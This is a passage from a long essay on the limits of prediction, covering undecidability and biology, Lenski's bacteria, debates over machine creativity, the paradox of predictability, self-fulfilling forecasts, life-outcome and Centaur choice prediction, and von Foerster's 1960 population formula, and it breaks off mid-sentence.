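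In one version, the mechanism copies the switches in order, so every switch matters eventually and anyone can work out when. In the other, it runs all possible computer programs, each a little at a time so that none has to wait for another to finish. Each program receives its own number as input, and when program *n* stops, the mechanism copies switch *n*. So switch *n* matters at some time if and only if program *n* eventually stops. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every switch, whether it will ever matter.

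This supports part of Kauffman's argument, because it describes a world with fixed laws in which nobody can fully state which variables the future will require. But it also shows that his conclusion does not follow. As with Rule 110, a fixed rule determines every step, and only questions about the unlimited future have no general answer. The strict result also does not apply to a finite biosphere. Palessandro notes that describing a large finite system in advance may still be impossible in practice, because the search would need more time, memory or energy than anyone has. This limit may hinder a biologist's forecast just as much, but it does not mean that the laws are incomplete.

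### Lenski's twelve populations

Physicists often use approximate theories that ignore most details. Kauffman and Roli deny that biologists can do this for the emergence of new functions. They argue that without a list of possible outcomes, nobody can assign probabilities or estimate how wrong a forecast will be. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from an experiment with bacteria.

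In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day his team moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the glucose runs out. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so it can grow the ancestor and its distant descendants in the same flask. The ratio of their growth rates gives the descendants' fitness relative to the ancestor.

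Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and the question was whether it was approaching a ceiling. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas, in which *w* is relative fitness, *t* is the number of generations, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data:

| Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|
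| *w* = 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*) | Fitness levels off at 1 + *a* |
| *w* = (*bt* + 1)ᵃ | Fitness rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling |

Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas, one with a ceiling and one a power law, to the first 20,000 generations and extended them to 50,000. The formula with a ceiling predicted values that were too low, while the power law came close to the measured fitness. The power law's exponent is about 0.1, so ten times as many generations make the bacteria only about a quarter fitter. By generation 50,000 they were about 70% fitter than the ancestor. Extended to 2.5 billion generations, the power law gives a fitness of about 4.7 times the ancestor's.

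Nobody can check that last number, but the forecast to 50,000 generations succeeded. It did not require a list of functions because relative fitness measures the combined effect of every improvement, whatever each one does. The researchers also had a reason to expect the pattern to continue. They derived the power law from a model in which bacteria with different helpful mutations compete, and each mutation helps less when the bacterium is already well adapted. In Norton's terms, the competition, the diminishing benefits and a daily routine that hardly changed were the local facts that licensed the extrapolation. Kauffman and Roli were therefore too quick to dismiss approximate theories of evolution, at least for overall fitness in a controlled environment.

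The flasks in the same experiment contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve populations unexpectedly began to eat it, and that population became several times denser. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski described the event in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008). They restarted evolution many times from frozen samples of that population, and citrate-eaters evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the new ability easier to evolve.

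In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount and colleagues traced how the bacteria gained the ability to use citrate in the presence of oxygen. The bacteria already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but normally used it only without oxygen. A duplicated stretch of DNA put a copy of the gene under the control of a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present. As with the swim bladder, the new ability came from an existing part working in new circumstances.

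The fitness curve did not predict that a population would evolve to eat citrate. It described populations competing for glucose, and Wiser and colleagues cut short the citrate-eating population's fitness record because the new food complicated the comparison with the ancestor. *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability* describes the general problem that many models of evolution consider a limited set of types chosen in advance. These models can make good short-term predictions, but they must fail when evolution produces a type outside the set.

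Eating citrate is a poor example of a function that nobody could have listed in advance. Citrate was in the flasks from the first day, and microbiologists use the inability to eat it in the presence of oxygen to help identify *E. coli*. In 1988, Lenski's team could have listed eating citrate as a function that might evolve, though not which population would evolve it or when.

The long wait also depended on the conditions. For *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (2016), Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favored eating citrate. They obtained 46 separate citrate-eating strains, some after as few as 12 generations and others within about 100. Other functions have also evolved more than once in nature. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently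 evolved strikingly similar eyes, and they accept that evolution is not simply random. A forecaster who knows which abilities an environment favors can sometimes name a likely function, even without knowing when it will appear or which mutations will produce it.

### Arguments that machines cannot create

If no algorithm can list the uses of a screwdriver, computers may also be unable to discover new ones. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that only organisms can identify and exploit new affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an agent meets in pursuing its goals. Because algorithms cannot do this, they conclude, full artificial general intelligence is impossible on any machine equivalent to a universal computer, including a robot. They also rule out truly open-ended evolution in software, but they allow that AI systems may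 become powerful and have impressively general abilities.

Even if no algorithm can list every use, an algorithm may still find new ones. No algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic and nothing else, but a simple program can print true sums that nobody has written down. To show that computers cannot find new uses, Roli and colleagues would need to identify a use that organisms can find and algorithms cannot.

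Roli and colleagues offer examples of human insight. One is a puzzle that assigns numbers to rows of digits. Algebra gives no simple rule, but the answer is easy once someone notices that each number counts the closed loops in the digits' shapes, two for an 8 and one for a 6 or a 9. Another comes from Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving into the next dark room. They conclude that insight is not algorithmic. But Wiles was describing what discovery felt like, which cannot show what kind of process in his brain produced it.

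*Naturalizing relevance realization* makes a related argument that organisms set their own goals and that no algorithm can completely capture how they work out what is relevant to them. If this is right, a program cannot do everything an organism does, but it may still recognise enough of what is relevant to make discoveries.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that engineers cannot build a machine with general human-like intelligence, because the human brain and nervous system form a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to emulate. Their argument leaves room for machines that excel at narrower tasks. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and do not prove that no other kind of theory could succeed. Builders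 also probably do not always need a model of what they are building, since natural selection produced brains without one.

The physicist David Deutsch also argues that nobody can forecast new knowledge, but he starts from the opposite assumption about computers. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including a brain, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. He thinks people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, but that nobody yet understands this process well enough to program it. He also thinks that finding more patterns in more data would not be enough. His argument therefore rules out real creativity only in programs that cannot create knowledge this way, and a future program might be able to.

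Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, apply Kauffman's distinction to current systems. They say that these systems are somewhat unpredictable but that their possibilities can be stated in advance, whereas some human art comes from a process whose possibilities cannot. This difference depends on what we choose to list. A language model that chooses from 100,000 pieces of text can give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 pieces, and a short rule describes them all. A similar rule describes every novel a human could write with the same alphabet. But if we try to list what people might do with the texts, the list is as open for the model's answers as for the novels.

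A defender could reply that an organism finds uses that matter to the organism itself, while a model's answers matter only to people. That difference may be important, but it concerns having purposes rather than producing something new. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) finds that whether people judge AI systems to be creative depends heavily on how they define and evaluate creativity.

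### Discoveries by machines

The AI system that found rules for 11 Turing machines is a small test of these claims. A program confirmed its proofs, but this shows only that the formal statements follow from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the statements are new and important.

If a system of this kind proves new and important theorems, it will be hard to maintain that mathematical discovery needs an insight no algorithm can have. Defenders of that view might turn to Kauffman and Roli's claim that a theorem contains no information that was not already in the axioms. But by that standard Wiles created nothing new either, so they could not also cite his account of dark rooms as evidence for a special human power.

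Finding a new use for an old molecule would be closer to Kauffman's own examples. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on molecules they had tested against *E. coli*, then used it to search a collection of existing drugs and drug candidates. The search identified halicin, a compound previously studied as a possible treatment for diabetes, and laboratory tests showed that it killed many kinds of bacteria. Nobody had known of this use, but the researchers had decided beforehand to look for antibacterial activity. To count strongly against Roli and colleagues, a model would have to identify an unexpected function that nobody had set it to look for.

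Deutsch can still ask whether a system that proves theorems also proposes new explanations and tests them against alternatives, because a correct proof does not show how the system found it. Landgrebe and Smith can accept that a machine proves any number of theorems, since proving theorems is much narrower than matching human intelligence in general. Roli and colleagues can say that the system has no needs of its own and does not care which problems it solves. That may well be true, but it does not limit how many theorems the system could prove or how many antibiotics it could help find.

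## Human choices

A friend tells a woman in a restaurant that she will order the paella, and she orders something else to prove him wrong. This isn't puzzling, because friends often guess badly. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) replaces the friend with a forecaster who claims to know every scientific law and the initial state of the universe. She asks whether anything could stop a person from doing the opposite of whatever this forecaster announces, and most people would say no.

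If determinism is true, the laws and the past fix which dish the woman will order, and a forecaster who knew both should be able to predict it. Yet she can order something other than the dish he names. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Popper made a similar point about classical physics in 1950, and many others joined the debate after the philosopher Michael Scriven published "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" in 1965.

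The word "human" in Scriven's title is misleading, because a simple machine can also act contrary to a forecast. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a superintelligent predictor that has to forecast whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. It announces its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a red or a blue button, and a small circuit then lights the bulb of the other colour. The predictor is wrong every time, even though it knows how the circuit works, knows all the laws of physics and has unlimited computing power. A developer could get similar behaviour from a language model by showing it a forecast of its answer and instructing it to answer differently.

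### Why determinism survives

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) explains the failure with a little algebra. Let *P* be the announced forecast and *A* the action, each of which must be 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if *P* = *A*, but the circuit ensures that *A* = 1 − *P*. Both equations hold only if *P* = ½, which is neither 0 nor 1, so the announced forecast cannot be correct.

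The outcome is still certain. Suppose the predictor always presses blue when it cannot find a correct answer. It will then press blue at 11:59, and the red bulb will light at noon. An onlooker who understands both machines can correctly forecast both events, as long as the onlooker stays silent. Even the predictor can work out that the red bulb will light, but announcing this by pressing the red button would make it false. The paradox therefore refutes the claim that someone inside a deterministic world could correctly announce every future event, but it is consistent with there being only one possible future.

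In Scriven's own version, the forecaster keeps the forecast secret, but the person has the same information and computing power, works out what the forecast must be and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false forecast or none. Rummens and Cuypers reply that he confused what the information implies with what the forecaster can deduce from it. The information may imply what the person will do, even though the forecaster cannot produce that answer without changing it.

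The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay imagined scientists who could predict a person's brain as reliably as they could predict clockwork. If they showed her their forecast, reading it would change her brain and might make the forecast wrong. MacKay thought this made her choice "logically indeterminate" until she made it. Rummens and Cuypers point out that he counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not she saw and believed it. By that standard, no statement about anyone's future actions is true or false. It is more natural to say that a forecast she never saw was true, and that showing it to her would have created a different situation.

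The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's proof about the halting problem. As Takács explains Gijsbers's argument, someone who can run the forecaster's procedure and then do the opposite is like the program that defeats Turing's checker. The procedure will fail even if a being outside the universe runs it. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers's example works but denies that all cases are like it. He seems right, since anyone can work out what will happen with the two bulbs. Gijsbers's argument also applies only to the procedure the person copies, and a different one might predict her correctly.

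In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) argues that determinism never implied that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. As in Hoefer's example of the light-month, what the circuit does at noon depends on everything within one light-minute of it at 11:59. Light from the edge of that region reaches the circuit only at noon, so nobody beside it at 11:59 can have all the necessary information. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the circuit would still defeat a predictor that somehow had the information. Ismael therefore adds that the forecast is one of the causes of the event.

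Philosophers still disagree about how much this settles. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst considers the existing solutions inadequate. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox bears on determinism at all. Takács thinks the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", but she defines that term to include predictability from inside the world, so much of her disagreement with Rummens and Cuypers is about what the term means.

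We can also learn little about free will from the paradox, because a circuit with no will can make forecasts of its behaviour fail, and a person can act freely even when somebody predicted the act. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of a man who helps his neighbour fix a shed, as predicted, because he sees no good reason not to. Ismael finds a more interesting connection by contrasting "I'm going to be sick" with "I'm going to go for a walk". The second sentence expresses a decision, which she treats as a forecast that helps to make itself true.

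### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position without considering their own effect on the planet, but economists who publish a forecast have to consider its effect on the economy. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so prove wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect and still be right.

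Suppose a candidate named Smith would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters sympathise with whoever is behind, so each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% costs her 0.3 points. If *x* is the forecast and *V* is her share of the vote, both in per cent, then:

*V* = 55 − 0.3(*x* − 50)

| Published forecast | Smith's actual share |
|---|---|
| 55% | 53.5% |
| 53.5% | 53.95% |
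| 53.85% | 53.85% |

The pollster's forecast of 55% would have been right if it had stayed private, but once published it is 1.5 points too high. To find a forecast that will be right after publication, the pollster sets *V* equal to *x*, which gives *x* = 70/1.3, or about 53.85%.

This works for any continuous response, meaning one without sudden jumps. If the forecast is 0%, Smith's share cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it is 100%, her share cannot be higher. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between her share and the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. The gap must therefore be zero somewhere, and at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, the forecast is correct.

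There may be several fixed points. Suppose instead that voters like to back a winner. Forecasts of 40% or less leave Smith with 30% of the vote, forecasts of 60% or more give her 70%, and between those levels each extra point in the forecast adds two points to her share. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 70% would then all come true, so a trusted pollster could choose the winner and still have a perfect record. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that there is only one fixed point if changing the forecast always changes the result by at most a fixed fraction of that change. The first example meets this condition, with a fraction of 0.3.

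*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a forecaster can become more accurate: learning and steering. A video service can learn what people already like, or it can steer them towards videos whose success is easier to predict. Its forecasts may improve either way. If forecasts influenced what people did, a good record is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands those people.

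A correct forecast may also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can match the probabilities of the outcomes they produce yet explain none of the differences between people. For example, if people decide by coin toss whenever a forecaster gives them even odds, a forecaster who gives everyone even odds will have the odds right, but the forecasts won't show who will do what.

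Barrow, a British cosmologist, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Simon's theorem cannot apply to discrete choices. Votes are discrete, so Smith can get exactly 70/1.3 per cent, which is seven votes in every thirteen, only if the number of voters is a multiple of 13. The objection matters little if voters respond gradually and the pollster rounds to the nearest point, but it matters a great deal if many voters switch together. For example, if enough people vote against whoever leads the forecast, Smith might get 45% when the forecast gives her 50% or more, and 55% otherwise. Like the circuit with the two bulbs, these voters would then make any published share wrong.

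Forecasting a probability instead of a vote share can restore continuity. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a confident forecast persuades a candidate's supporters that they need not vote. In the model, a candidate who would have a 90% chance of winning without a published forecast has about a 64% chance if the forecast is 90%. If the forecast is about 78%, her chance is also about 78%, so the forecast is correct.

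A forecast that would come true may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. A pollster would need to know, for instance, whether the coefficient in Smith's election was 0.3 or 0.1. But published studies differ on how strongly polls push voters towards leading or trailing parties (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*).

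Palacio-Vera's model lets people revise their expectations after a forecast proves wrong. If many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, a correct public forecast may be possible even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. If nearly everyone copies what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast that everyone believes can make itself true. But in *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a more general economic model a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

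### Davidson on mind and law

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social science is making a correct private forecast. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think such forecasts can never rest on exact laws about what people think and want.

In "Mental Events" (1970), he accepted three principles that seem to conflict:

- Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones. A decision can make an arm move, for example.
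- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law, one without exceptions, covers the two events.
- No strict laws connect mental events with physical events.

Davidson held that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is itself a physical event. A decision to vote, for example, is also an event in somebody's brain. A strict law covers that event only when it is described in physical terms, not when it is described as a decision to vote. Someone could therefore know the entire physical history of the world and still be unable to predict a single decision described as a decision.

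Davidson's argument for the third principle depends on how people work out what others believe. If a man carries an umbrella on a dry morning, his neighbour may infer that he expects rain, but only by assuming that he wants to stay dry and is not using it as a walking stick. If the man then says he expects sunshine, the neighbour has to reconsider these assumptions together and look for the combination that makes him most reasonable. Physicists can explain electrons without treating them as reasonable. A strict law linking a brain state to the belief that it will rain would settle what the man believed regardless of everything else he said and did. Davidson compared statements that join mental and physical terms in this way to "all emeralds are grue", because the terms are not suited to each other.

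The best-known objection, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed, is that Davidson makes the mind powerless. If strict laws cover events only under their physical descriptions, the fact that an event is a decision seems to make no difference to what it causes. In Ernest Sosa's example, a loud gunshot kills someone, but it would have been just as deadly with a silencer. Davidson answered that one event causes another however anyone describes them, so it makes no sense to ask which description did the causing. This answer does not settle the objection, because people can sensibly say that the bullet's speed mattered to the death and the noise did not, and they can also ask whether an event's being a decision matters to its effects.

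Kim also raised a problem that matters more for forecasting. Davidson accepted that two people could not be physically identical and yet have different thoughts. If this is necessarily true, a complete physical description guarantees what a person thinks, which looks very much like the strict law he denied. In any case, Davidson allowed rough generalisations about people, with exceptions. His argument does not establish how accurate forecasts based on these generalisations could be, so researchers have to test the forecasts.

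### Six outcomes at age 15

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers collected information about them at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Before most of the age-15 data became public, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg, Alexander Kindel and colleagues used the data for a forecasting competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. They reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

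The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. Teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the outcomes that the organisers had withheld for others. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

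The organisers scored each set of forecasts with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect set of forecasts scores 1, and a set no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best forecasts scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89.

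The winning teams used complex machine-learning methods, yet they did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables that an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The teams also tended to make large errors on the same families, which suggests that a different method would not have helped much.

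In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. Some important events had happened after the last data the teams received. Other influences were missing from the surveys or were measured only crudely. The roughly 2,100 families with known outcomes were also too few for a model to learn how thousands of variables combine.

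### Ten million choices

Marcel Binz, Elif Akata, Matthias Bethge and colleagues (2025) had far more success in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They created their model, Centaur, by training an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that happened earlier in the session.

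They tested it on participants whose choices they had left out of the training. They scored it by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69.

| Model | Average score | Equivalent probability for the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Models that psychologists designed for particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
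| Llama before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models in almost every experiment. It also predicted them well when the researchers changed a game's story, added a third option to a two-option game, or tested it on logic problems unlike anything in its extra training.

Binz and colleagues also presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and this claim drew the strongest criticism. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that the model could recall 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. These results are good reasons to doubt that Centaur works like a human mind, but they do not show that its forecasts fail in the kinds of experiment it was trained to predict.

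In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions at all. In one test they replaced the task description with an order to answer "J" every time. A model that understood the order would have obeyed it, but Centaur continued to favour the choices that participants had made in the original experiment. It had apparently learned to rely on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. These patterns do help predict what a person will do next, but a forecaster who relies on them may fail when a new task gives them a different meaning.

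When Centaur predicts a participant's twentieth choice, it can normally see the first nineteen. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues instead had it simulate a participant by continuing from its own earlier choices, and its behaviour differed systematically from that of real people. This criticism matters more for long forecasts. Binz and colleagues had found closer matches when they ran such simulations on a few tasks.

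### Why the two tests differ

The scores from the two projects measure different things, so 0.2 and 0.44 are not directly comparable. But Centaur's task was easier. It had to predict a person's next choice, often a few seconds away, using a record of everything the person had just done. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict what would happen over six years without new information along the way.

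An experimenter also limits what can affect a participant. The instructions list the options, everyone sees the same kind of screen, and the session ends before much else can happen. This comes close to satisfying the clause "and nothing else" that Ismael thinks a complete description needs. But over six years, a family's employer may close, a relative may move in, or a new teacher may take an interest in the child, and a survey taken at the start would include none of these events.

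The amount of data matters too. Centaur was trained on data from thousands of people doing many of the same tasks as the participants in the main test, in addition to the text Llama had already learned from. In Norton's terms, the fixed design of each experiment was a local fact that justified extending the results from one group of participants to another. Few facts about a child's first nine years give similar support to a forecast of the next six.

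Defenders of fixed laws can attribute the poor forecasts for families to missing information, an explanation the interviews partly support. Defenders of an open future can reply that some of the later events were not yet settled when the children were nine. The Challenge's results cannot show which side is right, because an unmeasured cause and a true chance event leave the same error in a forecast. Centaur's success does not show that choices follow strict laws either, since the model predicts only probabilities. It would give the same forecast for two people with the same record in an experiment, even if they went on to press different keys.

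## The population formula of 1960

The Fragile Families teams could say little about a single family six years ahead, but totals over many people are often steadier, as a casino's takings are. In November 1960 the Austrian-born physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, claimed in the journal *Science* that one formula had described the population of the whole world for about two thousand years. They had collected 24 estimates of past populations, and the curve that fitted them best was

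*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Its typical error was about 7%. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. The .87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday, and the authors put that date in their title.

### Infinity on a fixed date

A population that grows by 2% every year doubles about every 35 years. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date. Von Foerster and his students assumed instead that the growth rate rises as the population does. In the simplest version the growth rate is *N*/*C*, where *C* is a constant, so the number of people added per year is

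d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*

Under this equation, 1/*N* falls at a constant rate of 1/*C* per year, so it reaches zero on some date *D*, when *N* becomes infinite. This gives *N* = *C*/(*D* − *t*), a hyperbola. It is the 1960 formula with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

For *N* to double, the time left before *D* has to halve. At the start of 1960, about 67 years remained. Under the formula, the population doubles in roughly the first 33 of those years, again in the next 17, and again in the next 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years because each takes about half the time left. Mathematicians call a date like *D* a finite-time singularity, and some forecasts of AI progress use curves that have one.

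Even very weak feedback makes the population infinite in a finite time. If the growth rate is proportional to *N*^ε, for any positive ε, then *N*^(−ε) falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero, at which point *N* is infinite. The assumption that the growth rate rises with population in this way therefore guaranteed an infinity, and the 24 estimates determined only its date.

The formula also had to fail some time before that date. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population. If each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. From the end of 2022, the formula requires faster growth than that.

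### The formula and the count

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The last count comes from the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

For about three decades the formula's predictions were too low. In 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" by the American systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, whose *Papers on World Population* lists the article among several checks of the formula. Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) reports the historian Alan MacEachern's view that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population fell below its predictions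 around 1993. But in 1958 the United Nations' demographers had projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the actual population than the formula's 6.9 billion.

Von Foerster and his students defended their forecast by saying it extended the record by only 4%. The 4% is correct in years, but it is a poor measure of how far they were extrapolating. On their formula, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the birth of Christ and 1958. It would double more than three times between 1958 and 2020, then infinitely often in the seven years after that.

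The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula gives only about 1.6% for that year and does not reach 2.3% until 1983. The population was therefore growing faster than the formula required when the acceleration ended, and the lead it had built up kept the total above the curve for another thirty years. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still worked long after the feedback behind it had stopped.

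### Halving the birth rate

Último Segundo quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster's analysis was right just as it stopped being valid. The demographer Dean Spears adds that the population boom came mainly from falling death rates, especially among children. More newborns survived because of better health care and nutrition, while parents went on having large families.

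The birth rate limits how fast the world's population can grow. In 1960 there were about 35 births and fewer than 20 deaths a year for every thousand people. Even with no deaths, the population could have grown by no more than 3.5% a year unless the birth rate rose, and the formula gives faster growth than that from 1998 onwards. Birth rates fell instead. As more children survived, and as women gained education and access to contraception, couples in most countries chose to have fewer children. Demographers call the move from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. They had already described it in Europe by 1960, so people could have imagined such a change.

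Von Foerster and his students proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control that would keep the population steady as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, it would have to lower births. They calculated that the birth rate had to fall by about half, with slightly more than two children in an average family. The birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. Their paper can hardly have caused this, because growth peaked only about three years after it appeared, so their forecast did not clearly defeat itself.

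They did not expect an infinite number of people. Their subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has grown before. They answered demographers' attacks on the paper with an article that contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". TIME (1960) told its readers that von Foerster did not really believe the date and was using the equation to get attention. The day, 13 November, was a private joke because it was his birthday. The calculation gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

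Von Foerster enjoyed the confusion. He had trained as a magician before he became a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that he and his co-authors first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, then decided it would "be squeezed". When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then had to rewrite it when he learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke.

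He seems to have been more serious about the cause of the growth. The paper says with "considerable confidence" that technology, which had kept pace with the population for a hundred generations, would do so for at least three more. This prediction has been broadly right about food so far.

### Two thousand years or three hundred

The authors also ran their formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. They presented this as fun, and sensibly attributed the failure to their theory's assumption that people could communicate with one another, which loses its meaning in the distant past.

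The more recent past is a more serious test of the formula, which gives about 95 million people for AD 1. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) puts the figure at around 200 million and nearly constant for more than five centuries, with another interruption in growth at the Black Death. A curve that always accelerates cannot reproduce either the plateau or the later interruption.

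They tested the formula by dividing 1 by the growth rate, which should give a straight line falling to zero in 2026. It did for about the first 290 years of what they call the Industrial Revolution era, but then the pattern reversed for six decades. This test is more sensitive than comparing totals, but they first smoothed the scattered historical estimates, which may make the line look straighter than the evidence warrants.

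Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reached a similar result by plotting 1/*N* against time. From 10,000 to 3000 BC the population grew at a roughly constant rate, tripling in about three thousand years. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when the number of people added per year roughly quadrupled. Only the period from 1700 to 2000 follows a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's. Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth later than Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues do, mainly because he tracked the total population, which left the curve decades after the growth rate had begun to fall.

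Von Foerster and his students had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted the critical date to within 110 years from the evidence available in her time. Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 has its singularity in 3130. With modern estimates of the population up to her day, Elizabeth would probably have been wrong by about a thousand years. The pattern that seemed to span two millennia therefore held for about three centuries. A single curve fitted the earlier record mainly because the early estimates were few and rough.

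Because the population can't be infinite, Yakovenko bends his hyperbola into a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. The count of 8.3 billion in 2026 is already slightly above that peak, though he used World Bank figures, which run a little lower than the UN's. The predicted fall is much harder to believe, because deaths would have to exceed births by about 75 million a year on average for 32 years, whereas births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. The UN expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko took the shape of the bend from a technique that physicists use to avoid infinities, and no evidence about families or ageing supports it.

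### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his students thought that people who communicate can form a coalition against nature, and that a larger coalition does better. In 1993 the American economist Michael Kremer turned a version of this into an economic model with three steps:

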